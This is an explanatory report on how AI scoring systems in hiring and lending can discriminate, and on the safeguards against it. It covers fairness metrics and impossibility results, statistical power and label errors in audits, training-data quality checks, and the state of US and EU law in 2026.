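# Data Quality Evaluation and Independent Audits of AI Systems as Safeguards Against Discrimination and Loss of Trust

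## Discrimination by AI systems and the safeguards meant to prevent it

An AI system discriminates when it treats people worse because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, or puts people who share that trait at an unjustified disadvantage. The problem arises where employers, lenders, public agencies and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or medical care. Most of this software scores or ranks people with a statistical model trained on past records. The provider of a system builds or sells it, and the deployer, often a different organisation, uses it.

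Four safeguards are meant to prevent this kind of discrimination: evaluation of the training data, privacy and security features, independent audits, and oversight by people and institutions. Their supporters also expect them to protect public trust, meaning people's willingness to rely on a system. Trust differs from trustworthiness, since people can trust a biased system or distrust a fair one.

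### Direct and indirect discrimination

Laws against discrimination list the traits they cover, known as protected characteristics. In US employment law these are race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which several federal agencies issued under the previous administration.

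Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as a lender would if it took ten points off every woman's credit score. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. US lawyers call the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact. The leading American case on indirect discrimination is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees, and neither had a significant relation to success in the job. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without any intent to discriminate. This account of the case comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice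 Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine.

Discrimination by AI systems is mostly indirect. *When Machines Discriminate* (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026) points out that hardly anyone designs a system to discriminate, and that trade secrecy and complexity make it hard to find out when a system does treat people differently. Removing a protected characteristic from the data is not enough to prevent this, because other variables, known as proxies, can still carry information about it. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and a long career break for sex. For this reason, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, calls simply deleting the characteristic naive.

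### How bias enters a hiring system

Suppose a retailer receives 200 applications for call-centre jobs, 100 from men and 100 from women, and buys a system that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their CV.

Discrimination can start with the choice of what a model predicts. Suppose a provider is building a hiring model for a call centre. No database records who is a "good employee", so the provider needs a label, a recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, and picks "stayed at least two years". If the call centre's old shift pattern drove out parents of small children, and mothers more than fathers, the label reflects the shift pattern as much as anyone's ability. Even a model that predicts the label perfectly will then score women lower.

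The provider trains the model on data about the retailer's past hires. Few of them were over 50, so the model has little information for assessing older applicants. The data also include ratings from managers who rated men more generously. The Joint Statement lists both problems, unrepresentative datasets and historical bias, along with errors in the data.

Discrimination can also arise in the model itself. Training picks up whatever patterns predict the label, and a career break or a spell of part-time work may predict it well. These can act as proxies for sex even when sex is not an input to the model. Developers may not know how much weight the proxies carry, because the inner workings of many models are opaque to them.

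The retailer, not the provider, now chooses a threshold, say a score of 70, above which applicants get an interview. If many women score in the high sixties, choosing 70 rather than 65 affects women considerably more than men.

Finally, problems can arise from the setting in which a system is used. A year later, the retailer might apply the same scores to technical support jobs, which they were not designed for. Or busy recruiters might stop reading after the first page of the ranking, which makes the real threshold much higher than 70. Inspecting the training data would not reveal either problem.

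### Measuring a gap

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends or advances. If 50 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women score above 70, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The retailer's system narrowly passes, but it would fail with 39 women instead of 40, because the ratio would be 0.78.

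The impact ratio also changes with the threshold. If 80 men and 72 women score above 60, while 20 men and 12 women score above 80, the same model has a ratio of 0.9 at a threshold of 60, 0.8 at 70 and 0.6 at 80. A test result for a scoring system therefore means little unless the test used the threshold the deployer will use.

Even if the system had no tendency to favour either sex, a gap of ten points or more would appear by chance in roughly one in six pools of this size. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would appear in fewer than one in 100,000. Ferrara criticises the four-fifths rule and other fixed cut-offs for ignoring group size, which leads to false alarms about small groups and missed gaps in large ones. The problem is worse when an auditor looks at combinations of traits, such as Black women over 50, because each combination has fewer members. Adverse impact under the US guidelines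 therefore depends on statistical significance as well as the ratio.

Selection rates do not measure whether the system judged people correctly. Suppose 50 of the men and 50 of the women could do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Advanced | 50 | 40 |
| Able and advanced | 40 | 32 |
| Not able but advanced | 10 | 8 |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 18/50 = 36% |
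| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 8/50 = 16% |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |

The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it advances. Precision is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. A manager who looks only at the applicants who reach an interview will see no problem, because four in five are qualified among both men and women. Yet qualified women are almost twice as likely as qualified men to be rejected.

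Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and equalized odds requires equal false positive and true positive rates (the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate). The retailer's system meets neither standard, though its precision is equal across groups. Anyone with a list of applicants and outcomes can compute an impact ratio, but calculating error rates requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers rarely find out.

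### Four safeguards from data collection to use

Evaluators should examine training data before the provider builds a model. They check whether the dataset is representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the system, look for errors and missing groups, examine what the label measures, and search for proxies for protected characteristics. They cannot calculate the system's selection rates at this stage because it has not yet produced any scores.

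Engineers build privacy and security features into an AI system during design and development, and the features operate for as long as the system runs. Typical features remove names from records, encrypt the records, restrict who can open them and log changes to the model, to control access to personal data and guard against tampering. They do not compare results across groups, and they can make such comparisons harder, because nobody can compute an impact ratio for women without knowing which applicants are women. Under strict conditions, EU law allows the use of sensitive data to find bias.

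An independent audit takes place once a working system exists, either just before release or at intervals afterwards. The auditor neither built nor uses the system, has no stake in the result and examines the system against stated criteria. In hiring, the auditor usually examines the system's outputs by computing selection rates and impact ratios by group, as New York City requires each year for automated hiring tools. An audit that relies on records of real applicants can be independent without being a pre-deployment test, which takes place before the system affects real decisions.

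Human and institutional oversight takes place while the system is in use. A recruiter who can overrule a score reviews individual decisions. A compliance team or a regulator can inspect totals, logs and complaints, and may notice a pattern that no recruiter could see from one case. Oversight is the safeguard best placed to catch problems that arise from the setting in which a system is used, such as the retailer's move to technical support jobs, but by then the system has already affected people.

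### A gap, a violation and enforcement

Records and arithmetic can show whether a gap exists, but a court decides whether it is unlawful, and whether anyone acts on it depends on agencies, claimants and money. News reports and company statements often confuse these questions, describing a ratio of 0.75 as "illegal bias" and a ratio of 0.85 as proof of fairness.

An impact ratio cannot by itself settle a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work. The Office of Legal Counsel describes such a case in three steps. First, the claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative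 with a smaller impact. The ratio bears only on the first step, and even there the claimant must tie the gap to a specific practice, such as the CV scorer, and not to the retailer's hiring in general. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) emphasizes the second step. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, thinks the law's test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

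Equal selection rates across groups do not rule out discrimination either. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another. The effects cancel out and the selection rates match, but individuals still face different rules depending on their group.

Testing for discrimination statistically requires records, and US employers may soon file fewer of them. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other bodies count their workers by race and sex. The reports don't cover applicants, so they could not be used to calculate selection rates, but they helped enforcers decide where to start investigating.

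### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Providers of such systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, so the Act writes much of the four safeguards into law. These requirements do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The first date applies to the uses that the Act lists by name, including hiring and credit, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

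The US federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, though the statute remains in place. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it national policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, quoted that policy when it announced that it would bring no more claims of this type. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates the announcement to August 7, 2026. By then, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through a rule that Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April and that took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that it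 is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau's reading. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In housing, Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, describes a January proposal to withdraw the federal regulation and leave the matter to the courts.

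The central document on employment is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026. The Office concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had outperformed the others. The Office interprets disparate impact as only a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, so an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Few CV scorers would fail that test, whatever their impact ratio. The Office does not address age discrimination, and it accepts that statistics can still serve as evidence of intent. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders have replied that the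 opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and overlooks the majority's own way of reconciling disparate impact claims with claims of intentional discrimination.

The federal government is moving away from the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed them from its own hiring regulations effective July 31, with limited effect on private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its own rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the rule would not bind other agencies in their use of the Guidelines.

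None of this repeals Title VII. Disparate impact is in the text of the statute, and neither an agency nor the president can remove it, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* stresses. Workers can still sue, and states can act too. NFHA (2026), a fair housing organisation, reports that in September fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. An employer whose audit finds a racial gap therefore risks a claim from applicants or a state if it keeps the system. If it changes the system to narrow the gap, it does something the Office of Legal Counsel regards as intentional discrimination.

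## What theory says a test before deployment can show

An employer faces that choice only after someone has found the gap, ideally before the system has rejected anyone. Theory in statistics and computer science shows that even a careful pre-deployment test has limits. Fairness measures conflict, test data can share the faults of the training data, real gaps can go undetected when groups are small, and a result holds only for the population tested.

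### Fairness measures conflict when base rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome that a model predicts. In a hiring example with 100 applicants in each group, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B can do the job, perhaps because the advert reached fewer trained people in group B. The model has the same error rates in both groups, advancing 80% of the applicants who can do the job and 20% of those who can't.

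| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 50 | 20 |
| Able and advanced | 40 | 16 |
| Not able but advanced | 10 | 16 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

The model satisfies equalized odds, but half of the people it advances from group B cannot do the job. It also fails the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. To raise precision in group B to 80% without losing able applicants, the model could advance only 4 of the 80 group B applicants who cannot do the job. Its false positive rate would then be 5% in group B and 20% in group A. Equal selection rates would mean advancing 50 people from group B, at least 30 of whom could not do the job.

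A better algorithm would not remove the conflict unless it made almost no mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the quantities in one equation, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If precision and the true positive rate are the same in two groups but the share of people with the predicted outcome differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless there are no false positives. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that precision was equal for the two groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants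 and 39% of white defendants in the Broward County data reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. Such a score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to have the outcome. The theorem combines calibration with two further conditions: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, here 0.5 and 0.2. If x is the average score of able applicants and y that of the others, then

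0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 (group A)

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 (group B)

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Meeting all three requirements approximately is more feasible than the theorem suggests. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allowed groups to differ by up to five percentage points in precision and in both error rates. Many combinations of rates then satisfied all three requirements, provided that base rates differed by less than about 20 points. For example, if 50% of group A and 40% of group B were able, a model could advance 80% of the able people in both groups, with false positive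 rates of 20% and 17% and precision of 80% and 76%. If only 20% of group B were able, keeping its error rates within five points of group A's would leave its precision below 60%, compared with 80% for group A. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people whose selection would meet the requirements, and often found them. But the search used known outcomes, so it does not show that a model could have made such a selection in advance.

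Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision by letting base rates change. People may respond to rewards and penalties, for instance by training for a job when passing the screen brings a larger reward. In the model, an institution first equalises error rates by randomly altering some decisions, then adjusts rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike, which makes precision equal too. However, the same decision can then have different consequences depending on a person's group. For example, an employer who paid men and women different bonuses for passing the same screen would be discriminating directly.

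### Which measure should govern

When a system cannot satisfy every fairness measure, the tester has to choose among them. Precision tends to matter more to the decision-maker and error rates more to applicants, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022). Philosophers have asked whether some of these measures concern fairness at all. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates is not a matter of fairness.

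*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) extends the criticism to almost every measure. In its example, two rooms each hold 20 people, and each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 coins have a chance of 0.75 and 8 have a chance of 0.125. In room B, 10 have a chance of 0.6 and 10 have a chance of 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, each room has ten heads. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in. Yet the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, and precision is 75% in room A and 60% in room B, because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Of the eleven measures Hedden considers, the example violates all but calibration within groups.

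Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a group's error rates depend on how many of its members are close to the threshold, so error rates can differ between groups even when the system treats equally risky people alike. They would usually prefer the most accurate risk estimates available and a single threshold for everyone.

Calibration also has weaknesses. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lender could score applicants only by the default rate in their neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority borrowers default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated but still shut out creditworthy minority applicants who live in areas with high default rates. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, adds that everyone belongs to many groups. A score calibrated for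 women and for men may be badly wrong for women over 50, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness, because nobody demands it in ordinary hiring. A reply to Hedden on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website argues that the coin example does not apply to most machine learning systems in use.

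The coin example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but not that they usually do. Room membership, unlike the groups compared in hiring, has no history of discrimination and does not affect the coins. Hedden accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, so a gap in error rates in hiring is a good reason to look for a cause, such as a proxy or a faulty label.

Checking more measures helps, but no list of them is complete. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever two groups' data differ, a system can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail another one. For example, a hiring model might advance 40% of men and 40% of women but no women with a career break. A tester would have to think of comparing men and women with career breaks to find this. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.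 The proof counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, even if its cause is innocent, so it doesn't imply that every system discriminates. It does mean that passing a finite checklist cannot certify a system as fair. The paper also shows that well-chosen additional tests shrink the largest difference that can remain hidden.

### Test data with faulty labels

Error rates compare a model's output with recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong. Suppose a clinic serves two groups, and 100 people in each need treatment. The records show all 100 in group A but only 60 in group B, whose members saw doctors less often. A model that matches the records perfectly has a measured false negative rate of zero for both groups. But it misses 40 of the 100 people in group B who need treatment, so its true false negative rate for that group is 40%.

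Testing on held-out data, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not help, because those records have the same fault. A hospital algorithm trained on the cost of patients' care had this type of flaw, because cost was a poor measure of need. The selection rates here, 50% and 30%, do not depend on the labels, and their impact ratio of 0.6 would hint at the problem. But the provider could answer that group B needs less treatment, and the test data could not disprove this.

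The damage from label errors depends on whether their rates differ by group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if labels are wrong at the same rates in both groups, a model with equal error rates across groups on the recorded labels also has equal true positive rates on the correct labels. If one group's labels are worse, this is no longer guaranteed, and the test can give a "false impression of fairness".

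When labels are wrong, the measured gap between groups can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) trained models to mark out regions of pictures and deliberately corrupted some of the labels, keeping the clean labels to calculate the true gap. On a dataset of faces, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer relying on the measured gap would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer. Outside such experiments, developers usually have no clean labels that would reveal the mistake.

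Testers can still examine how much their conclusion depends on the labels. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for criminal justice, where the records show arrests and not offences. They varied their assumptions about how far arrests misrepresent offending in each group, and found that even a small bias could overturn a finding about the fairness of a risk score. In the clinic example, if the records miss 10% of the need in group B, the model's actual false negative rate for that group is 10%, and if they miss 40%, it is 40%. The tester can report that range, but narrowing it takes outside evidence, such as a medical examination of a random sample. Another option is to predict something that the records capture better. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers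 believe are less biased than arrests for minor crime.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Even with perfect labels, chance can produce a gap or hide one. For selection rates, the usual check is the two-proportion z-test. If groups of n₁ and n₂ people have selection rates p₁ and p₂, and p is the rate for everyone together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen in about one test in 20 if there were no real difference. The retailer in the earlier example advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. This gives z = 0.10/0.070 = 1.4, so the gap is not significant. The same rates would be significant with about 190 people in each group.

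A test with 190 people per group would still be unreliable. If the system's true selection rates are 50% and 40%, the gap in a sample will be below ten points about half the time, and the test will miss it. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 390 people per group. With 100 per group, the chance is about 30%, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

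An audit needs far more applicants to detect a gap when a job is selective. Selection rates of 5% and 4% give an impact ratio of 0.8, but the difference is statistically significant only with about 3,300 people per group, and an audit needs about 6,700 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 people per group, rates of 50% and 48% differ significantly although the impact ratio is 0.96. An audit therefore needs to report both the size of the gap and the uncertainty around it.

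Testing combinations of characteristics leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, two age bands and disability status make 40 combinations. Even if 2,000 applicants were spread evenly, each combination would have only 50 people. If one combination was selected at a rate of 50%, a lower rate for another would be significantly different only if it was about 30% or less. Real applicants are not spread evenly, so some combinations would have only a handful of people. Bell and colleagues also show that base rates tend to differ more between combinations than between the broad groups, which worsens the conflict between fairness measures.

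Testing many groups also raises the number of false alarms. If no real gaps exist, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this raises the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 40% from about 390 per group to about 740. An auditor who applies the correction without collecting more data is therefore more likely to miss real gaps.

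The impact ratio is especially sensitive to chance because it divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which may be high by luck. If each of the 40 combinations has 50 members and a true selection rate of 45%, the highest observed rate will typically be about 60% and the lowest about 30% by chance alone. The lowest group's impact ratio would then be about 0.5, even though the system treats every group alike.

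Ferrara proposes a test that adapts to group size. It uses a conventional significance test for large groups and, for small ones, Bayesian inference, which expresses uncertainty as a range of probabilities. The test also identifies a "no-power zone", where the group is too small for the data to reveal a gap. Reporting that zone would stop readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence that there is no gap. Auditors can also enlarge their samples by pooling data from several jobs or employers, though this can hide a gap within one job.

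### Distribution shift

A test result shows how a model performs on the people in the test data. The result may no longer hold when the system is used on a different population, even though the model has not changed. Statisticians call this change in population distribution shift.

Suppose a model advances 60% of applicants with call-centre experience and 30% of those without, regardless of sex. The provider tests it on a population in which 60% of both men and women have experience. The model selects 48% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. Among the retailer's applicants, 60% of men but only 20% of women have experience. The selection rate for men is still 48%, but the rate for women falls to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. The impact ratio is then 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

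The provider can predict this failure before release by recalculating the selection rates, if the retailer tells it how many applicants have experience. This does not work when the relationship between experience and performance changes, as it might if the retailer used the scores for technical support jobs. The provider would then need outcomes from the new job, which do not exist yet. Employers' test data also often cover only past hires, whereas the system will score everyone who applies.

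Using a system can also change the population it is used on. In Penn and Patty's model, people respond to how an institution classifies them. Similarly, applicants who learn what a CV scorer rewards may acquire those skills or just rewrite their CVs. Some groups may find it easier to respond than others, so the gap between them can change after release even if the software doesn't. A test before deployment can at best estimate that response.

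### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The last step of a disparate-impact case is to determine whether an equally effective alternative would have had a smaller gap than the model at issue.

For software, this means comparing models on accuracy and impact ratio. Suppose the retailer's model is 80% accurate and has an impact ratio of 0.7. An equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.85 would be a less discriminatory alternative. If every model with a higher ratio were less accurate, the claimant would have no equally accurate alternative to offer. The retailer's model would then be on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

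*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof by Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas that identifying the least discriminatory alternative is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. However, the proof concerns finding the best alternative, and a claimant needs only one that is better than the model in use. Laufer and colleagues also found that an alternative may be less discriminatory only on the data used to find it, which is a greater problem in practice. Distribution shift can therefore invalidate the search for an alternative as well as the original test.

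Claimants also lack the means to search, because courts have been reluctant to make companies share models and training data, and training a comparable large model costs more than most claimants can afford. Cen and colleagues propose estimating the frontier from small models instead. The claimant trains as few as seven, each with a different penalty for unequal results, and measures each model's prediction error and gap. The claimant then fits a formula with seven constants to these points to predict where the frontier would lie for a model as large as the employer's. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and training set. If the employer's model is far from the predicted frontier, the employer could probably have built a better one.

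The evidence for the method is thin. Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data for 10,000 people, and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. They used 100 penalties and trained three models for each, far more than the minimum of seven. Several sets of constants fitted the results, and the method does not yet provide a margin of error. It also measures the gap in average scores, whereas applicants are affected by selection rates at a particular threshold. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court may reject proof that an alternative exists unless it sees the alternative, although the estimate could help a claimant get access to the model.

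A developer can search much more easily because it has the model, data and computing power before release. Cen and colleagues cite a proposal by Black and others to make a reasonable search before release a legal duty. Without such a duty, employers have reasons not to search, including the risk of reverse discrimination claims since *Ricci*.

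## Evaluating training data: methods and experiments

A provider can evaluate training data for causes of discrimination before it has a model to test. *Data Quality Awareness* (Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, 2024) defines data quality as fitness for use, so the same records can be good enough for one purpose and unsuitable for another. Most checks produce a simple number, but experiments suggest that the faults that are easiest to count, such as too few records about one group, often matter less than faulty labels, which are much harder to detect.

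### Checks on a small loan dataset

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which applicants will repay a personal loan. The bank has records of 1,000 past loans, 700 to men and 300 to women, with ten fields in each record. The label is "default" if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind with payments, and "repaid" otherwise. By this definition, 140 men (20%) and 90 women (30%) defaulted, so a model trained on these records will probably score women lower.

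The evaluator starts by writing down what the model is for and whom it will score. The bank intends to use it for everyone who applies online and expects half of them to be women. This reveals a gap in the data, because the records cover only people the bank accepted.

The next checks cover accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI* (Quaresmini and Primiero, 2023) reports that most authors treat these four dimensions as basic.

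- Accuracy is how close a recorded value is to the true one. The evaluator compares a random sample of records with original documents, such as payslips. If income is wrong for 2 of 50 men and 6 of 50 women, the error rates are 4% and 12%. A two-proportion z-test gives 1.5, so the sample is too small to show whether the difference is real.
- Completeness is the number of filled cells divided by the number of all cells. If 80 records lack an income and nothing else is missing, the dataset is 99.2% complete, but the income column is only 92% complete.
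- Consistency is the share of records that obey a rule. If 12 loans have a final payment dated before the loan began, consistency with that rule is 98.8%.
- Timeliness is the share of records recent enough for the task. If 600 loans date from a period when the bank lent only to people in full-time jobs, only 40% of the records reflect its current practice.

Dong and colleagues warn against using a dataset's overall completeness to judge the completeness of a single column. In their example, a dataset is 50% complete, but its price column is only 25% complete.

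To check representativeness, the evaluator compares each group's share of the data with its share of the expected applicants. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, use the difference between two groups' shares:

representation difference = share of men − share of women = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

The difference is zero among the expected applicants, so women are clearly under-represented. Combinations of traits can have even less data. Suppose the records include only 10 women over 60, although the bank expects about 100 in every 1,000 applicants. If 2 of the 10 defaulted, the true default rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. Software can list every combination with fewer than, say, 50 records, but someone has to decide which traits to combine. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using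 Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) points out that methods for correcting unbalanced data usually assume that the developer already knows which group is under-represented.

Missing values may also be more common in one group. If the 80 missing incomes belong to 35 men (5%) and 45 women (15%), the difference is statistically significant (z = 5.3, against the usual threshold of 1.96). Deleting the incomplete records would leave 665 men and 255 women, reducing the share of women from 30% to 28%. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that such deletion, which many machine learning libraries do by default, can bias the sample.

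Label errors are harder to find. One tool, Cleanlab, trains a model and looks for labels that conflict with its predictions. Suppose the average predicted chance of repayment among loans labelled "repaid" is 85%. If a loan labelled "default" has a predicted chance of 92%, the tool flags it as a probable error. At the bank, it flags 14 of the men's defaults and 18 of the women's. Staff check the files and find that 2 of the men and 15 of the women had not defaulted. These borrowers had agreed payment holidays with the bank, which its software recorded as missed payments.

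The tool may miss other errors of this kind. Quaresmini and Primiero explain that it assumes the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, not on anything else about the person. That assumption fails when errors are more common in one group. They also point out that the set of labels may be incomplete. A system that labels faces "male" or "female" has no correct label for a non-binary person, however carefully the annotators work.

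To search for proxies, the evaluator trains a second model to predict sex from the other fields and measures how well it does. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "probably female" score than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the only useful field is part-time work, which 60% of the women and 10% of the men do. Counting ties as half,

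AUC = 0.6 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.75

Real datasets have many fields, and together they often reveal sex or ethnicity much more accurately than any single one.

The last check is whether the label measures what the bank wants to avoid, which is losing money. The label records late payment instead. Of the 138 men and 75 women who actually fell 90 days behind, 23 men and 30 women later repaid in full.

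| Label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Default as recorded | 140/700 = 20% | 90/300 = 30% |
| Default after correcting errors | 138/700 = 20% | 75/300 = 25% |
| Never repaid in full | 115/700 = 16% | 45/300 = 15% |

Correcting wrong labels removed about half of the recorded gap of ten percentage points, and choosing a better label removed the rest. Software helped correct the labels, but choosing a better one depended on someone asking what the bank wanted to predict. All these comparisons require the bank to know each borrower's group, but the law limits the collection of data on some traits, such as ethnicity.

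### Datasheets, Article 10 and technical standards

Later users of the dataset can repeat or question these checks only if the bank documents them. One common format is the datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

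Such documentation can prevent mistakes in cleaning. *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a US census dataset in which many people have no recorded occupation. According to the datasheet, the question typically did not apply to them, for instance because they were under 18. A developer who filled the gaps with the most common occupation would assign false occupations to children. Documentation can also be wrong. The documentation for a well-known German credit dataset implies that more than 96% of the borrowers were foreign workers. Guha and colleagues considered this a probable error and left the column out.

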